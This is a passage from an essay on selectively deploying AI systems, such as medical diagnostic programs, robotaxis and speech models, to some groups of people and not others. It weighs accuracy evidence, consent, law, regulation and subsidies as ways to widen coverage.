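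Excluding people by race is more troubling than excluding them by sex. Goetz and colleagues think that a biological difference can justify selective deployment, but that exclusion on social grounds may repeat past injustice. Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics* that if a program's accuracy depends on race where it should make no difference, the program has probably learned something other than the disease, such as how hospitals treat different patients. Excluding the group does not correct this, and the program may also fail the majority when a hospital changes its routines.

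Skin photographs are a partial exception, because pigment changes what the camera records. But a rule based on image colour would still be more accurate than one based on race, since people of one race can have very different skin tones. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (2025) recommends reducing differences between racial groups within a single model, without sacrificing its performance. That is preferable where it works, but it needs data from the missing group.

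The law may also forbid the exclusion. American civil rights law prohibits racial discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and European Union law prohibits it in healthcare and the supply of services. Vandersluis and Savulescu worry that such rules favour releasing a system to everyone, even if this delays the release for all or harms the people the system does not suit. A hospital that withheld a system to protect a patient might have a good defence, but it would need evidence of the likely harm, which a single validation photograph does not provide.

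The data are also hard to collect for legal reasons. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI*, describe a conflict between checking results by group, protecting privacy and complying with discrimination law. A hospital that records no sensitive information can miss unequal care, but collecting that information carelessly can harm the same patients in other ways. The researchers recommend collecting the minimum information for a stated lawful purpose and limiting who can see it.

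### Are the accuracy figures good enough?

The argument so far assumes that the program works for the majority, but Gallifant and colleagues doubt that developers can know this when they decide whom to exclude. Early tests take place under the most favourable conditions a program will ever have, so the majority may benefit much less than it seems. They find it especially worrying if a program already fails some groups at that stage. Doctors also change what happens to patients when they act on a program's advice, so the measures from the early tests may no longer be valid.

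Later evidence supports them. *Validation is not enough*, a review of several medical programs, found that good validation results did not guarantee acceptable performance in hospitals. Confirmed diagnoses often took days or weeks to arrive, and other outcomes took months, so hospitals tended to discover failures late.

The accuracy figures for each group can also be wrong in a way that testing more patients would not correct. Lee and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, finger clips that measure blood oxygen, whose errors differ between racial groups. If a developer treats the oximeter's readings as the right answers, a program can look equally accurate for every group while reproducing the device's errors.

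These objections are strong, but they are not reasons to include the smaller group. If the evidence is too weak to justify using a program on the majority, it is even weaker for people who hardly appear in it. But the evidence does not prove that the program would harm them either. Gallifant and colleagues want hospitals to run a silent trial first, and do not choose between selective and equal deployment. Including the excluded group in the trial would expose them to no risk from the program's advice and would give hospitals much better grounds for keeping or lifting the restriction.

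### Offering the tool to everyone with a warning

A developer could publish the program's accuracy for each group and let people decide whether to use it, instead of excluding anyone. Vandersluis and Savulescu consider this a serious alternative if the program is accurate enough to be useful to the smaller group and the figures are reliable. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) found that performance varied with patient characteristics in several medical prediction tasks, and they also connect fairness with openness about such differences.

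Accuracy figures are scarcest for the people who most need them. If a developer tested its app on ten melanomas in dark skin and the app caught six, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, and an honest label would have to give that range.

Even exact figures can mislead. Suppose 10,000 people in each group photograph a mole, and the app correctly clears 80% of healthy people in both groups:

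| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| People with melanoma | 100 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| Melanomas missed | 5 | 4 |
| Chance that an all-clear is wrong | 1 in 1,585 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 1 in 22 | 1 in 334 |

Someone with dark skin may decide never to use the app after reading that it misses 40% of melanomas, or may trust it completely after reading that an all-clear is wrong once in 2,000 times. Both statements are true, but neither is enough for the person to decide what to do about a mole that has been growing for a month. A useful label would add that an all-clear is no reason to cancel a doctor's appointment.

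Informed choice therefore requires the range as well as the estimate, the meaning of each result, and a comparison with the care the person could get otherwise. Very few apps come with this much information. The other care must also be available, because a person who can choose only between the app and no care is not choosing freely. In a hospital, the patient may not know that a program has read the scan, so the hospital would have to tell them and let them refuse. Adults who understand all this have a reasonable claim to decide for themselves whether to accept the risk.

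Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, suggest changing the threshold for the worse-served group instead. Both work at GSK, like Vandersluis. They model this on a bowel cancer test that measures blood in stool and misses more cancers in women, whose samples tend to contain less blood. England used a threshold of 120 micrograms per gram for both sexes, while Sweden used 40 for women and 80 for men. Detection became more equal, but more women had a colonoscopy that found nothing.

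That is acceptable if the follow-up is safe. In one trial that Abdulrahman and Trengove cite, about 12,000 people had a colonoscopy and none had a perforated bowel or died within 30 days. They recommend the method only when a false alarm does little harm, a person checks the result, and tests have shown that a program misses too much disease in a group. They expect adjustment by race to be more controversial than adjustment by sex.

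A hospital can also restrict a program less drastically. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a program that looks for urgent problems on chest X-rays has been tested on too few cases from one group of patients. The hospital records this gap in the evidence rather than assuming the program is safe for them. It can then have radiologists check that group's X-rays more closely, or stop the program from deciding on its own whose X-ray is read first.

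### Women, children and drug trials

Medicine has tried before to protect people by excluding them from drug trials. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, regulators became much more cautious about testing drugs on women who might become pregnant. In 1977 the FDA advised companies to leave women who could have children, even those using contraception, out of the earliest drug trials unless the trials were for life-threatening diseases. Children were also largely left out because they could not consent and researchers did not want to put them at risk.

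Excluding women and children from drug trials only partly protected them, because they still took the drugs after approval. In the late 1950s, newborn babies died after doctors gave them the antibiotic chloramphenicol in doses that their bodies could not clear. Leaving children out of trials moved the risk from a small, closely watched group to a large one that nobody was studying.

The United States reversed the policy in 1993, when the FDA withdrew its advice and Congress required research funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women and minorities. Later laws rewarded companies for testing drugs on children and allowed the FDA to require such tests. Including women was not enough, because someone also had to examine the results for each sex and act on them. In 2013, about twenty years after approving the sleeping pill zolpidem, the FDA halved the recommended dose for women,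 who clear the drug more slowly and could still be drowsy when driving the next morning.

The old policy left women out of testing and then let them take the drug. Withholding a program from dark-skinned patients while continuing to test it on them does the reverse, and is far easier to defend. But a company that excludes a group from both testing and use repeats the old mistake, because doctors may use the program on those patients anyway. The company also has less excuse than the drug companies had, because it can test a program on patients' scans without affecting their care, whereas testing a drug requires giving it to people.

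### Why consent cannot widen a driving domain

Patients can accept a risk from a medical program partly because most of it falls on them. But a false all-clear for tuberculosis also puts a patient's family at risk of infection, and false alarms use up other people's appointments. Driving normally puts other people at risk, since a car can hit anyone on the road.

Ruben Brunt might sign a form accepting the risk of riding in a Waymo through Solano County before the company has validated its cars there, but the form could cover only Brunt. A child cycling there has not agreed to the risk, and may belong to a family that will never order a Waymo. In a discussion of vaccine mandates, Muralidharan and colleagues note that no reasonable view of personal freedom allows drunk driving, because the danger to others is too high. The same reasoning applies to a passenger who wants to ride in an untested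 car.

A robotaxi company needs evidence that its car is at least as safe as the traffic it replaces, for people outside the car as well as inside. The car does not have to be perfectly safe. Pedestrians already face human drivers, so a robotaxi that hits fewer of them makes them safer even though they never consented to it. But a good average safety record is not enough, because total deaths can fall while deaths among pedestrians or children rise, as Koopman and Widen pointed out.

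Selective deployment is also largely impossible on the road. A hospital can decide not to use a program on patients it serves badly, but a taxi company cannot withhold its cars from pedestrians its cameras detect poorly, because they will be crossing the street anyway. Refusing passengers does nothing to protect these pedestrians. If a car were worse at detecting wheelchair users or people with dark skin, the company could keep it off some streets or run it more slowly, but otherwise it would have to correct the fault before release. Vandersluis and Savulescu similarly conclude that when hospitals cannot reliably identify the patients at risk, everyone should wait.

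### What a responsible restriction needs

Supporters and critics of selective deployment agree on more than the dispute suggests. Most of them could accept these conditions:

- A hospital should not rely on a program for patients whom it would serve worse than their other care.
- Those patients get the other care promptly, and to an equivalent standard.
- The developer states publicly whom it has left out, and why.
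- Testing on the excluded group continues, silently if necessary.
- A named person or committee has the power to tighten or lift the restriction, and reviews it when new evidence arrives.

The last condition owes most to Lee and colleagues, who want every deployment to name who can restrict, pause or retire the program.

Muyskens and colleagues would allow some programs that help everyone but help some people more than others, whereas a strict egalitarian would not. When evidence about a group is missing, Vandersluis and Savulescu would withhold a program if its performance for that group is unpredictable, while Lee and colleagues would sometimes allow it with closer human checking. Closer checking seems better for a scan that a radiologist will read anyway, because the hospital learns something and the patient risks little. Withholding is safer for an app that people use alone at home.

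The hardest disagreement is about when the majority should get the program. Vandersluis and Savulescu would let the majority use it before it is equally accurate for other groups, provided that regulators enforce a plan for those groups. Gallifant and colleagues doubt that anyone knows enough at that point to say whether even the majority will benefit.

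## Rules, money and data that widen coverage

A company has little reason to serve excluded people if testing its system on them costs more than they will pay. Governments and charities can change this by requiring evidence, requiring service or paying for the missing data. But an evidence requirement on its own can narrow coverage.

### Rules about evidence

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical programs. Article 10(4) requires makers to train and test these systems on data that reflect whatever is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which they intend people to use them. A program for reading chest X-rays in rural Romania, for example, should not depend entirely on scans from teaching hospitals in Paris.

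Article 42 makes it simpler for makers to show that a system complies with Article 10(4). The authorities presume that it does if the makers trained and tested it on data from the intended setting. The presumption depends on where the data came from, not on how well the system performed, though other articles cover accuracy and bias.

These articles do little for robotaxi passengers or most chatbot users, because cars come under separate EU vehicle rules and an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system. Makers of medical AI may also have a long time to prepare. The Act as passed applied the high-risk requirements to listed uses such as hiring from August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

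In January 2025, the US FDA published draft guidance recommending that makers of AI devices test them on people who resemble the intended patients and break down the results by characteristics such as age, sex and race. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, so a maker can propose another way to show that its device works.

Both approaches leave the maker to decide whom the system is for. A company with no data from Portugal can collect some, or it can leave Portugal out of the stated use and comply just as well. The eye-screening company from the earlier examples shows which it is likely to choose. Each group needs 299 clean cases at $100 each, or $29,900. Suppose the company earns $5 a year from each patient and has to repeat the test every year for a new version:

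| People in the group | Yearly income from the group | Cost of the test | Likely response to a strict evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $2,500,000 | $29,900 | Test |
| 20,000 | $100,000 | $29,900 | Test |
| 1,200 | $6,000 | $29,900 | Exclude the group |

Without the rule, the company might sell the program to all three groups untested. Under the rule, the group of 20,000 gets a tested service, but the group of 1,200 loses the program because it falls below the break-even point of 5,980 people. A public grant of $23,900, about $20 for each member of the smallest group, would make it worth testing the program on them too.

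Real makers seem to be disclosing more. Almarie and colleagues found that 15.5% of the devices authorised in 2024 came with information on the race or ethnicity of the people tested, and they cite 3.6% for devices up to 2023. But a maker can describe its test patients without recruiting new ones, so this is weak evidence of wider testing. Researchers could look for narrowing by comparing successive labels for the same product, such as EyeArt.

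### California's goals for robotaxis

California has tried more directly to influence who gets served. When its Public Utilities Commission decided in November 2020 to let robotaxi companies charge for rides, it adopted a goal to "improve transportation options for all, particularly for disadvantaged and low-income communities", and another to extend the benefits to people with disabilities. The commission set no numerical targets for either goal. It thought it was "too soon" for uniform targets because some companies planned a general taxi service and others a shuttle for a single community.

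Companies must instead report the census tracts where trips begin and end, and describe their outreach. The commission's announcement of the decision, CPUC (2020), also lists wheelchair-accessible rides and the level of service to disadvantaged communities.

San Francisco's transport agencies and the Los Angeles Department of Transportation had warned that companies pursuing profit might leave disadvantaged communities behind. Waymo replied that it was too early for detailed equity goals, and that letting companies charge fares would encourage them to expand, including into low-income areas. *Comments on Proposed Decision of California PUC Commissioner Shiroma*, from the disability group DREDF, strongly opposed allowing the service without any access requirements for the vehicles. Streetsblog SF's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* (2020) called the commitment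 to equity "perhaps rhetorical".

Waymo was right that paid service would lead to expansion, but it is much harder to say who has gained from that expansion. The trip records could largely settle the dispute about rich and poor neighbourhoods in Los Angeles, but companies have claimed confidentiality for much of what they report. The public versions contain monthly totals of trips, passengers and miles, which cannot show whether South Los Angeles gets worse service than Santa Monica.

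The commission said in 2020 that it could reconsider targets as the market matured. Waymo's paid service area has grown much larger since then, so the original reason for waiting is now weaker. CPUC (2025) announced new proceedings on robotaxis, covering subjects such as airports and unaccompanied minors. The rule changes one commissioner proposed in September 2026 contain no targets for serving particular communities.

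KQED reported that ride-hail drivers and local officials want cities to have more control over robotaxis. A city with that power could require companies to serve its poorer districts as a condition of entry, or it could keep robotaxis out to protect the taxi trade.

If the commission set a target for trips that start in poor districts, a company could meet it by collecting visitors from a stadium there. Average waiting time would be a better measure of what residents get, as long as the company also reported the requests it turned down. Any target should cover only streets where the company has validated its cars, or it would push the company to drive where it hasn't validated them.

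### A 10-cent fee for accessible rides

California pays for some service that the market would not provide. Its Access for All programme collects a fee on each trip with a ride-hailing company such as Uber or Lyft, and spends the money on wheelchair-accessible vehicles. An analysis for the California Legislature gives the legal minimum as 5 cents a trip, and the California Public Utilities Commission charges 10. For 2026–27 the commission approved $15.4 million, which 17 local bodies will distribute. Solano County is included, so a wheelchair user there may get a subsidised ride from a human driver before Waymo arrives.

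The fund collects little from each ordinary trip. At 10 cents a trip, raising $15.4 million takes 154 million trips. If an accessible ride needed a subsidy of $50 (an invented figure), the money would pay for 308,000 of them, or one for every 500 ordinary trips. To judge whether that is enough, the commission would need to know how long wheelchair users wait and how often they cannot get a ride.

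A company can also reduce what it owes by spending on accessible service itself. Uber requested such a reduction for the second quarter of 2026 in its *Advice Letter No. 42A Supplement* (2026). This makes sense if the company can provide rides more cheaply than a local agency could, but the regulator then has to check what the spending achieved.

Smith and Wansley, in *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), suggest making every robotaxi wheelchair-accessible. This would avoid much of this work, because everyone would use the same fleet and nobody would have to monitor a separate service. Some passengers would still need the help that bus and taxi drivers give. Smith and Wansley would impose the requirement only once accessible robotaxis are clearly viable. Until then, they would have federal regulators prioritize accessible designs when companies request exemptions from vehicle standards.

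The Los Angeles Department of Transportation argued in the 2020 proceedings for accessible design from the start, because converting vehicles later costs more. Smith and Wansley themselves say that a government can regulate a few young fleets fairly easily but will meet more resistance once millions of people depend on them. If "once viable" has no date or test, the companies may buy tens of thousands of inaccessible cars before anyone decides that the condition has been met.

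### Universal service, from taxis to telephones

Older transport and telephone rules required companies to serve nearly everyone. Many American cities limited the number of taxis, fixed the fares and required drivers to accept any passenger. The limit on numbers kept busy areas profitable, and those profits were supposed to pay for trips in quiet ones.

Suppose a taxi company makes $2 on a trip downtown and loses $10 on a trip to the outskirts. Five downtown trips pay for one to the outskirts. If a rival serves only downtown and charges $2 less, the first company has to match the price and can no longer cover its losses on trips to the outskirts. Economists call this creamskimming, and it was an early complaint about Uber and Lyft. A robotaxi company with a small service area could do the same to taxis that have to serve the whole city.

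The taxi rules did not always work. Smith and Wansley recall drivers in Manhattan who pulled away when they heard that the passenger wanted to go to Brooklyn. But they note that when cities dropped the rules between the 1960s and 1980s, fares rose and service got worse, and most large cities brought the rules back.

Telephone companies have had similar duties for much longer. In June 2024 the CPUC refused to release AT&T from its duty to provide basic phone service to anyone in its California territory who asks for it. American phone companies also pay a share of their revenue from interstate and international calls into a national fund, and usually pass the charge on to customers. The fund pays out roughly $8 billion a year for rural networks, low-income households, schools, libraries and rural health care. The charge rose from under 6% of that revenue in 2000 to more than a third by 2025,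 largely because people moved to services it does not cover.

California's 10-cent fee could have the same problem. It applies to companies that connect passengers with drivers, and Smith and Wansley explain that robotaxi companies do not meet that legal definition. If passengers switch from Uber drivers to Waymo's own app, the fund will probably shrink even though wheelchair users will need it as much as before. The legislature has extended the programme to January 2032, which leaves time to include robotaxis.

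The effect of a phone subsidy is harder to establish than its cost, because many recipients would have had a phone anyway. About 94% of American households already had one when Congress set up the present system in 1996. In general:

cost per extra person served = subsidy per recipient / share of recipients who would otherwise go without

If a phone subsidy is $10 a month and only 5% of recipients would otherwise have no phone, the programme spends $200 a month for each person who gains one. Hardly anyone in a rural county can use a robotaxi today, so nearly every subsidised rider there would be new. But the subsidy for each trip would probably have to be much larger, because the cars would often drive empty.

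Smith and Wansley would give the money to people with low incomes rather than to places. They worry that cheaper rides in the suburbs would encourage sprawl, but they see a better case for temporary support that helps a service start in thinly populated regions. Their preference makes sense within a city that already has robotaxis. But a voucher is useless to someone in Solano County if no robotaxis go there, so it cannot replace a duty to expand.

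When the British regulator Ofcom auctioned mobile licences in 2013, one licence required the buyer, O2, to offer indoor 4G coverage to 98% of the UK population by the end of 2017, and to at least 95% in each of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. O2 met the target. Without the minimum for each nation, O2 could have left out most people in Northern Ireland and still reached 98% overall, because so few people live there. A regulator could set a similar requirement for robotaxis, with a minimum for each income group or county.

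### When leaving people out is illegal

American discrimination law is a poor tool for getting companies to widen their service areas. It prohibits a company from drawing its map to avoid Black residents, but it generally does not stop one from avoiding a neighbourhood because few people there order taxis. In April 2025 President Trump also ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal effects. In 2016 Amazon's same-day delivery left out predominantly Black districts in several American cities. Amazon said it had chosen areas by the number of subscribers and the distance from its warehouses. It extended the service after press coverage, which probably worked faster than a lawsuit would have.

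A 1984 federal law requires local authorities to make sure that cable television companies do not refuse service to a group of residents because of their area's income. The authorities must also give a company reasonable time to reach everyone. Robotaxis have no equivalent rule.

European courts can look more closely at the effect of a boundary. In a Bulgarian case that the EU's highest court decided in 2015, the electricity company CHEZ had put meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it did this to prevent tampering. The court held that the practice could be unlawful discrimination unless CHEZ could show it was necessary and proportionate. It also held that a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could complain. A robotaxi company that left out a similar district would have to justify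 its decision, and good local test evidence might be enough.

Disability law gives individuals clearer rights. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a taxi company may not turn away someone who can use an ordinary car, or refuse a guide dog. It does not have to buy wheelchair-accessible cars, but any new vans it buys must be accessible unless it already gives wheelchair users an equivalent service. For robotaxis, this rule might lead a company to keep buying cars instead of vans, much as a rule requiring evidence can lead a manufacturer to shorten the list of patients its product is meant for.

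California's main civil rights law for businesses prohibits discrimination by primary language, but it does not require businesses to offer services in languages other than English. A chatbot company could therefore face more legal risk for banning Hausa speakers than for giving them poor answers. A 2024 federal rule is stricter for hospitals that take federal money. It requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights or care.

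The same rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule does not ban every exclusion, but a hospital would need evidence to defend one.

### Paying for speech and test images

None of these laws can produce a recording of someone speaking Fulani. Programmes such as Mozilla's Common Voice, the Lacuna Fund and African Next Voices pay for collections of speech or text, and the non-profit CLEAR Global has published measurements of how much such collections help. Its partners trained speech-recognition models on different amounts of data and counted the share of words the models got wrong:

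| Language and model | With less speech | With twice as much | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda, Whisper | 10.9% (100 hours) | 9.8% (200 hours) | 10% |
| Kinyarwanda, Wav2Vec-BERT | 10.9% (250 hours) | 9.6% (500 hours) | 12% |
| Swahili, Wav2Vec-BERT | 9.7% (200 hours) | 8.8% (400 hours) | 10% |

Across all its data, CLEAR Global estimated that doubling the hours of speech reduces errors by about 19%, but stressed that this was only an illustration. At that rate, halving the errors takes about 9.5 times as much speech. The gains in the table are smaller because these models were already fairly good. A charity would therefore do more by paying for the first 100 hours in a new language than for another 200 in Swahili.

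The recordings and transcripts also have to be good. A model trained on about 140 hours of Kikuyu got 25% of words wrong, far worse than one trained on 100 hours of Kinyarwanda. Some of the Kikuyu recordings had no transcript, and the transcribers had stored letters such as ũ in two different ways. In Fulani, where the data were also noisy, the best model got 40% of words wrong. That would still have met the 50% limit OpenAI used in 2025 for its list of supported languages, which is a good argument for a stricter limit.

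The Kinyarwanda speech was mostly clear, with one speaker and no background noise. A farmer calling an advice line from a market may get much worse results. But the model is cheap to run, transcribing a minute of speech in nine seconds on a graphics card that costs about $1,600.

If an hour of transcribed speech cost $100 (an invented figure), 200 hours would cost $20,000 per language, or $46 million for all of Africa's roughly 2,300 languages. That is about three times what California's accessibility fund will distribute in a year. The total is only a rough guide because some languages have too few speakers or no agreed spelling. CLEAR Global thinks current investment is too low to support most of these languages, and its project has also tried generating artificial speech to fill gaps in the data.

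Medicine needs collections for testing as well as training. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, a publicly funded American project, withholds some of its images from the public so that developers cannot train on them. FIND does similar work for tuberculosis software. In the eye-screening example, one set of 299 cases from the group of 1,200 would bring in $30,000 over five years, just above its $29,900 cost, if the company could reuse it for each new version. But developers gradually learn what scores well on a fixed test, even if they never see the images, so someone has to keep adding new cases.

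### Plans with dates

An evidence rule can hold up improvements if a maker needs new permission for every change. The FDA therefore lets a maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the maker will test them, and then introduce those updates without a new application. Almarie and colleagues found that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan. The plans were less common in radiology (15 of 125 devices) than in other fields (13 of 43).

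Such a plan could have covered EyeArt's third camera. These plans suit new equipment better than new kinds of patient, because the device has to keep the same intended use and the maker has to know beforehand what would count as a successful test. The number of plans is also a poor measure of coverage, since a maker can use one just to improve accuracy for patients it already serves. The FDA could encourage wider coverage by asking makers to include at least one under-tested group in each plan.

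Robotaxi companies publish much looser plans. Waymo's promise to expand gradually, which Maxwell reported, does not help Ruben Brunt decide whether to move closer to San Francisco. A regulator could require an opening date for each approved county, but a firm date might push a company to start before its cars were ready. A deadline for testing the roads and publishing the results would be safer. If the company then did not open in a county, people would know whether its cars had failed the tests or it had chosen not to operate there.

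A sunset date, on which an exclusion expires unless the maker renews it, also needs care. If the excluded patients then became eligible, they would get a program that hadn't been tested on patients like them. If the maker had to withdraw the program from everyone, the majority would lose a service that works. American drug law is a better model. The FDA can let a company postpone its studies in children until a stated date, and it publishes a letter if the company misses the date without a good reason. Companies that carry out studies in children at the FDA's request can earn six more months without competition from generic drugs.

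AI companies rarely have a patent period worth extending, so a regulator would need to offer a different reward, such as a faster review of the next version. If a company misses its testing deadline, making it pay into a testing fund would be more useful than sending it a letter. In the eye-screening example, $29,900 would pay for someone else to do the test.
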